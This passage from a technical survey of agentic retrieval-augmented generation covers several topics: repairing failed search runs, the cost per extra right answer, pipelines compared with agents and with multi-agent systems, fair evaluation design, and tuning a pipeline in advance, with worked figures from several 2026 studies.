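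These components all worked as designed, but none of them tests whether a page is true. More rounds won't help unless something triggers another search, and nothing does here because every score is high. To catch the error, the system would need a different check, such as comparing the dates of two versions or looking for a second source. The second source must be independent, because many web pages copy each other's mistakes.

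It is hard to say how often this happens. BrowseComp-Plus can't measure it, because its annotators marked the documents that support the right answer, not the ones that contain false statements. Pagadala and colleagues point out that BrowseComp-Plus also provides no direct evidence about conflicting versions of a company policy. Liang and colleagues have a category for agents that rely on a source without verifying it, for example by trusting a preview or a second-hand account, but the category applies whether or not the source was wrong.

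The closest test is Seal-0, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. *Bathys* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter search agent scored 61.3, the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both failed on nearly four questions in ten, though some failures may come from unhelpful pages rather than false ones. A direct test would plant a false page in a fixed collection, then record whether the grader accepted it and whether the final answer repeated its claim.

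### Repairing runs that have already failed

Most of the repairs that Liu and Zhu propose, such as blocking repeated queries and stopping once the evidence is sufficient, are still untested in their setting. They describe their estimates as upper bounds rather than realised gains. Liang and colleagues tested a repair with their system, SearchAuditor, in which a strong model (GPT-5.5) reads a failed run in three ways: as a whole, backwards from conditions that the answer doesn't meet, and forwards from the start. The same model then decides where the first decisive error occurred and writes an instruction for correcting it. The search agent resumes from that point with the instruction in its prompt.

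They tried this on LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that depend on recently published facts.

| What the agent received after failing | Kimi K2.6, failures repaired | Quest-35B, failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh start with no guidance | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| A general hint to reconsider, at the point of the error | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| SearchAuditor's instruction, at the point of the error | 17.4% | 10.3% |

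Resuming with the general hint did worse than starting again. Liang and colleagues explain that a resumed run keeps the reasoning that led to the error, so the agent tends to return to the error, whereas a fresh start discards that reasoning. Two simpler methods of diagnosis did not clearly improve on a fresh start either. A specific instruction only sometimes overcame the old reasoning. In a separate test, SearchAuditor with GPT-5.5 found the exact step of the error in 44.9% of cases.

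With these repairs, Kimi K2.6's accuracy on the whole set rose from 34.0% to 45.1%, compared with 40.0% after fresh starts. Both gains come from retrying only the runs that the researchers knew had failed. In ordinary use, retries could also replace right answers with wrong ones, so the break-even formula for revising drafts would apply.

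## What the added steps gain and what they cost

Every extra search, grade or rewrite takes time and money, even on questions the system would have answered correctly after one search. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers it corrects, how many right ones it makes wrong, and how well a simpler system would do with the same resources.

### A well-built pipeline against an agent

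Many studies compare an agent with plain RAG, which is easy to beat. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger baseline, a fixed pipeline with a router that decides whether a query needs a search, a HyDE step that rewrites the query as a hypothetical answer, and a reranker that reorders the top 20 documents. In the agentic version, a language model chooses whether to search or answer, for at most three turns.

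The evaluation used four datasets: financial questions, posts from an English grammar forum, Fever claims and Natural Questions. It tested the decision whether to search by mixing relevant queries with an equal number of off-topic ones. In the table, F1 combines the precision and recall of that decision, and NDCG measures the ranking of the top ten documents.

| Task | Measure | Plain RAG | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
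|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search, finance | F1 | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding whether to search, grammar | F1 | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to search, Fever | F1 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query, four datasets | NDCG | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the document list, two datasets | NDCG | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The paper gives the gap on Fever as 28.8 points, but the scores differ by 23.3. It also attributes the agent's low recall, 49.3%, to searching often when it shouldn't have, but low recall means that the agent skipped the search for about half the claims that needed one. Its recall and F1 together imply a precision of about 94%, so it searched for only about 3% of the off-topic queries. The agent may have judged many claims from memory, although its prompt warned that its knowledge might be outdated.

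The agent's lead in query rewriting came mostly from Natural Questions, where it was 7.8 points ahead. On the other three datasets, its lead averaged about one point. For the finance and grammar queries, searching with the user's own words worked better than either kind of rewriting. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the lead to the agent's freedom to decide whether and how to rewrite. But under its prompt, the agent always had to write a passage that answers the query, much as HyDE does, so it's unclear how much that freedom contributed.

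The agent did worse than plain RAG at refining the document list. It had no reranker and could improve the list only by searching again, which it did in 10% of cases. These repeat searches kept 53% of the documents on average, so they replaced only about 5% of the documents across all cases. The prompt may have discouraged repeat searches by telling the agent not to repeat actions unnecessarily. The pipeline's reranker took at most 2% of its running time, and a designer could give an agent one too.

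The paper's appendix also compares the pipeline's and the agent's final answers to the financial questions, as graded by a judge model. With three sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the pipeline answered 90.9% to 95.5% correctly and the agent 87.3% to 91.8%. The agent did better only with the smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, where it answered 58.4% correctly and the pipeline 51.4%.

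On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. The output average is high largely because the smallest model wrote three to four times as much text when it worked as an agent. Without that model, the average output ratio is about 1.25, and GPT-4.1-nano wrote less as an agent than in the pipeline.

These results apply to fairly simple searches. The average query had between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents, and none of the datasets was built around multi-hop questions, where a second search should help most.

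### The price of an extra right answer

The cost of a loop varies from question to question. Suppose each round has a 30% chance of triggering another, with at most two extra rounds. The average number of rounds is then

$$1 + 0.3 + 0.3^2 = 1.39.$$

No question takes 1.39 rounds, of course. 70% of them take one round, 21% take two and 9% take three.

Now suppose that a loop raises accuracy from 65% to 70% and the cost per question from 1 cent to 3 cents. Over 100 questions, the system gets five more right and spends 200 cents more, so the price of each extra right answer is

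$$\frac{C_1 - C_0}{A_1 - A_0} = \frac{3 - 1}{0.70 - 0.65} = 40 \text{ cents}.$$

The average cost per right answer rises only from 1.5 to 4.3 cents, which hides how expensive the last five were. If a right answer is worth $V$ and a wrong one does damage $L$, the loop pays off when $V + L$ is more than 40 cents. A system that checks drug interactions would easily meet that threshold, but a free shopping assistant might not. In the finance test above, the agent cost more, and with three of the four Qwen models it also gave fewer right answers. With those three, it would not have paid off however much a right answer was worth.

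Later rounds also tend to cost more than earlier ones, because an agent usually rereads everything in its context at each step. If the prompt takes 500 tokens and each search adds 2,000, an agent that searches $k$ times and then answers reads

$$500(k+1) + 2000 \cdot \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens. One search takes 3,000 tokens and three take 14,000, nearly five times as many. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

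### Larger gains on long documents

Loops have improved results far more in recent tests on long documents. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that can search a collection, look for a phrase inside a document, open part of a document, and summarise its findings when the context fills up. With GPT-5-mini, the system correctly answered 92.0% of the 150 questions in FinanceBench, which cover company filings averaging 143 pages. The same model scored 94.0% when given the pages containing the answer, so better searching could have added only about two points.

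Traditional RAG scored 24.24%, which isn't possible on 150 right-or-wrong answers, so the figure probably comes from a different set of questions or scoring method. The agent used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search. If the single-search token count also applies to the traditional system, each extra right answer took about 148,000 additional tokens.

On BRIGHT, a retrieval test with long web pages, the system used only 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranked a relevant page first far more often, with recall at the first position of 49.6%, compared with 8.4% for the single search. Suresh and colleagues present this as a 5.9-fold improvement, but a loop has more to gain when the first search is poor, and their single search was unusually weak because their search engine favours speed and scale. The best embedding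 model reached 27.8% with one search, and the improvement over that is about 1.8-fold. The agent's result is still impressive given that it used the weaker search engine.

*Agentic Search* (2026), from the French AI company Mistral, reports similar gains for a commercial product. Its FinanceBench test used 368 filings and GLM-5.2, an open model. Mistral's own figures separate the effect of repeated searching from the effect of better document-reading tools.

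| System | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One search | 26.7% |
| Loop that can only search | 79.3% |
| Loop that can also open, navigate and search within documents | 86.0% |

Repeated searching accounts for almost 90% of the gain. In one of the company's examples, from a different test, a user asks for total US defence spending in calendar year 1953. The first search finds reports that each cover part of the year. The loop searches again, opens a 1954 bulletin at the right page and adds up the twelve months.

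Mistral used its software's default settings, and neither company reports a fixed pipeline built for filings. Such a pipeline could, for example, first filter the documents by company and year, which might remove many of the errors without a loop. So the gains of roughly 60 points are over a basic system, and the advantage over a carefully designed one is unknown.

### Several agents at once

Dividing the work among agents raises the cost further. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts other agents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 searching, the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. For example, it listed the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent, which ran its searches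 one after another, failed to do so.

The 90.2% gain is relative, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, which could have risen from 40% to 76%, for example. The company also found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as a chat. The multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and a single agent allowed four times its usual number of tokens might have scored closer to it.

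Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to using enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. But more tokens don't necessarily help on a given question. In Liu and Zhu's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, failed searches were about two to three times as long as successful ones. Anthropic also gained more by upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 than by doubling the older model's token budget.

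*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, giving each system the same number of tokens for reasoning. The comparison used four models and two sets of multi-hop questions. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, while the best multi-agent design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. The debate led by 37.0% to 29.0% with 100 tokens, a budget that left almost no room for reasoning.

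They also offer a theoretical argument. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that agents write from $C$ and pass to each other. A message can leave out information about the answer but can't add any, so

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that makes perfect use of its context should therefore do at least as well. Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect several agents to become competitive when the context is long or full of distractions.

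The agents in that experiment reasoned without searching, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. When several agents search, they can read more documents between them than would fit into a single context. Running agents in parallel can also save time without using more tokens. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running agents and searches in parallel.

### What the averages hide

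Users notice the slowest answers more than the average one. On FinanceBench, Mistral's search-only loop took 108 seconds on average, but one answer in ten took 255 seconds or longer. Running agents in parallel makes the total time depend on the slowest one. If each of five independent agents has a 90% chance of finishing within a minute, the chance that all five do is only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. Anthropic's lead agent waits for every agent in a batch, so one slow search can delay the whole system.

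Each new part also brings settings to choose. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a pipeline with a single search has about 580,000 combinations of language model, embedding model, reranker and other discrete options, not counting settings such as the number of passages. A corrective loop adds thresholds, prompts for the graders and a stopping rule. These settings interact. For example, the same new reranker improved MetaRAG but halved SIM-RAG's accuracy.

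Debugging is harder too. Anthropic's users complained that agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor choice of source or a broken tool. Running the same prompt again might not reproduce the fault, because agents can take a different path each time. The engineers had to record every step before they could diagnose such failures. They also built a way to resume a run from the point of failure, because a small early fault can send every later step in the wrong direction and restarting a long run is expensive.

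The price per question doesn't include any of these costs. A team that runs a few hundred questions a month may spend more on maintaining the loop than on tokens.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether a loop is worth its cost, a test needs five things:

- An equal budget. If the loop uses three times as many tokens, the simpler system should be able to spend as much, for example on more passages or on a majority vote among several answers.
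- A strong fixed baseline, with a reranker and settings tuned on the same data.
- Versions of the loop with each part removed in turn. Otherwise a better search engine can make a useless checker look good.
- Intervals around each difference, from enough questions to make them narrow.
- Two controls: closed-book answers and answers from gold evidence.

The controls show how much room the loop had to improve. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without searching, 65% after one search, 70% with a loop and 90% when given the right passages. The single search gains 25 of the 50 points that evidence can add, and the loop gains 5 of the remaining 25. The model fails on the last 10% of questions even with the right passages, so those require a model that is better at using evidence.

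*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) isolated one feature of a loop, which is reading earlier results before writing each new query. It compared a system that did this with one that wrote all its queries before seeing any results. Both made four searches and answered from five documents. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 446 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, reading the results raised F1 by 1.66 points (95% interval −0.27 to 3.65) and used 3.68 times as many model tokens.

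This gain is surprisingly small for the central idea of multi-step search, and the true effect could be zero. The gain may be small because both datasets use public facts, so the model may already know the name it needs for its second query. The gain might be larger on a company's private files.

Ning and colleagues also measured how best to spend a testing budget. The variance of the estimated gain is roughly

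$$V = \frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma_Q^2 + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TR}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions, $T$ the number of search runs per question and $R$ the number of answers per run. The three $\sigma^2$ terms are the variation between questions, runs and answers. More questions shrink all three terms, whereas more answers per run shrink only the last. The designs in the table each used about 34 million tokens.

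| Questions | Runs per question | Answers per run | Standard error (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions. A test like this would need about 1,350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.66 points. Many tests in this field are much smaller, including the 50-question test on which APS-RAG's loop made no clear difference to accuracy.

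*An Iterative Self-Correcting Agentic RAG System* (Tiparadi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a gain that needs such a test. The system combines a corrective agent, a planning agent and a workflow agent under a router. The paper compares it with standard RAG on 120 cases, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table adds the widest 95% intervals that scores between 0 and 1 would normally allow, treating the two systems' results as independent.

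| Measure | Standard RAG | Agentic system | Difference | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Contextual relevancy | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

The gain in faithfulness is probably real, but it doesn't show that more of the answers were right. Answer relevancy, which measures how much of an answer addresses the question, was still only 0.42. The abstract doesn't report correctness or cost. The new system could also search the web, so a fair baseline would need the same access. The router chose the right agent for 48 of 49 queries (97.96%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to nearly 100%.

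Larger companies' tests have gaps too. Rashtchian and Juan chose a strong baseline for Google's system, with an advanced search engine and a reranker. But they compare the speed of two versions of their own agentic system, not of the agentic system and the baseline. This is how four of the comparisons measure up:

| Comparison | Cost against the simpler system | Strong fixed baseline | Parts removed | Intervals | Controls |
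|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrazzi and colleagues | Tokens and time | Yes | Stages tested separately | No | None |
| Suresh and colleagues | Tokens | On BRIGHT only | Yes | On BRIGHT only | Gold evidence |
| Mistral | None | No | Reading tools only | No | None |
| Rashtchian and Juan | None | Yes | No | No | None |

None of the four gave the simpler system an equal budget. Removing parts of a system can also change the explanation of its results. When Suresh and colleagues separately removed the summarising tool, the search for related meanings within a document, and the option to send several queries at once, recall with GPT-5-mini hardly changed, and it rose slightly in two of the three cases. Sending several queries at once reduced the average number of tool calls from 6.8 to 4.8, so its benefit was speed rather than accuracy.

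### Limiting and routing the searches

Capping the number of searches is the simplest way to save money. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, told six models how many searches they had left and removed the search tool when none remained. The table averages the paper's accuracy figures over the six models.

| Dataset | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No cap |
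|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% |

On HotpotQA, the second search raised accuracy by 15 points, the third added about 4, and removing the cap on searches added nothing on average. The strongest model, o4-mini, gained 6 points without the cap, so a better model may use extra searches more effectively. McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy levels off after about three searches, but on TriviaQA it kept rising, mostly because of DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini. Most TriviaQA questions ask for a single fact, so the cap may have lowered these two models' scores because they answered poorly without the search tool, rather than because they needed more evidence.

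Improving the search can take less time than repeating it. On HotpotQA, adding embeddings to keyword search raised average accuracy by 6.4 points, and adding a reranker as well brought the gain to 9.3. Planning and reflection helped the smaller models by 4 to 12 points but did little for o4-mini. These steps also require the language model to generate more text, which took up nearly all the running time in Ferrazzi and colleagues' pipeline. CRAG's small evaluator added only 0.15 seconds per question.

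A router can reserve the loop for difficult questions. In the earlier example, suppose a router sends 30% of questions to the loop, including every one the loop would correct. The average cost falls from 3 cents to 1.6, and the price of an extra right answer falls from 40 cents to 12. Real routers make mistakes. Adaptive-RAG's classifier cut average time by more than half compared with always searching repeatedly, but lost some accuracy. Suresh and colleagues send simple queries to traditional RAG and report promising early signs but give no figures.

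Tang and colleagues point out that a router can't detect its own mistakes, because that requires running the path it didn't choose. A company could run both paths on a random 2% of questions, which would cost little and show how often the cheaper path fails where the loop would have succeeded.

Anthropic puts similar limits in its lead agent's prompt. Early versions sometimes started 50 agents for a simple query. The prompt now recommends one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four agents for a comparison, and more than ten agents only for complex research.

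Better tools can shorten the loop. When Mistral let its models open and navigate documents, they used 24% to 34% fewer tokens on FinanceBench than in a loop with search alone. The average time fell from 108 to 71 seconds, and the 90th-percentile time fell from 255 to 154 seconds. Mistral gives no token count or time for a single search, which would presumably use much less of both, and it recommends a single search for direct lookups and predictable questions.

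### Tuning a pipeline in advance

A designer can also use agents to improve a fixed pipeline before anyone uses it. Strand and colleagues do this with Agentic AutoRAG:

1. The system writes an exam of 100 questions from the company's documents and records the sentences that support each answer.
2. It runs one version of the pipeline on the exam. If the retrieved passages lack a supporting sentence, the system counts a wrong answer as a search failure. If they contain every supporting sentence, it blames the answering model.
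3. One agent summarises the failures. Another reads the summary and a list of model prices and rankings, and chooses the next version to try.
4. After 30 trials, the system reports the versions with the best combinations of accuracy and cost.

Agentic AutoRAG uses an agent to tune an ordinary pipeline that searches once, so users don't pay for an agent with every question. On a collection of healthcare documents, its median result over ten tuning runs was 77% accuracy at $0.00074 per question. The strongest competing method, a statistical optimiser that started with 30 free trials, reached 71.5% at $0.00128. Agentic AutoRAG matched that accuracy at $0.00029, about 22% of the cost.

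The saving over the competing method is about a tenth of a cent per question. In a separate experiment, ten trials cost between $1.48 and $2.92, so the saving would cover a $3 tuning run after about 3,000 questions. The costs per question include only calls to language models, because the embedding models and rerankers ran on the team's own computers.

The healthcare accuracies are probably a little high, since each method's score comes from the same 100 questions used to select its best version. In the separate experiment, which used new questions, Agentic AutoRAG still scored higher, by 82.5% to 78.6% on HotpotQA and 33.0% to 30.1% on MuSiQue. The low scores on MuSiQue show the limit of these pipelines, none of which could use the result of one search to write the next query.
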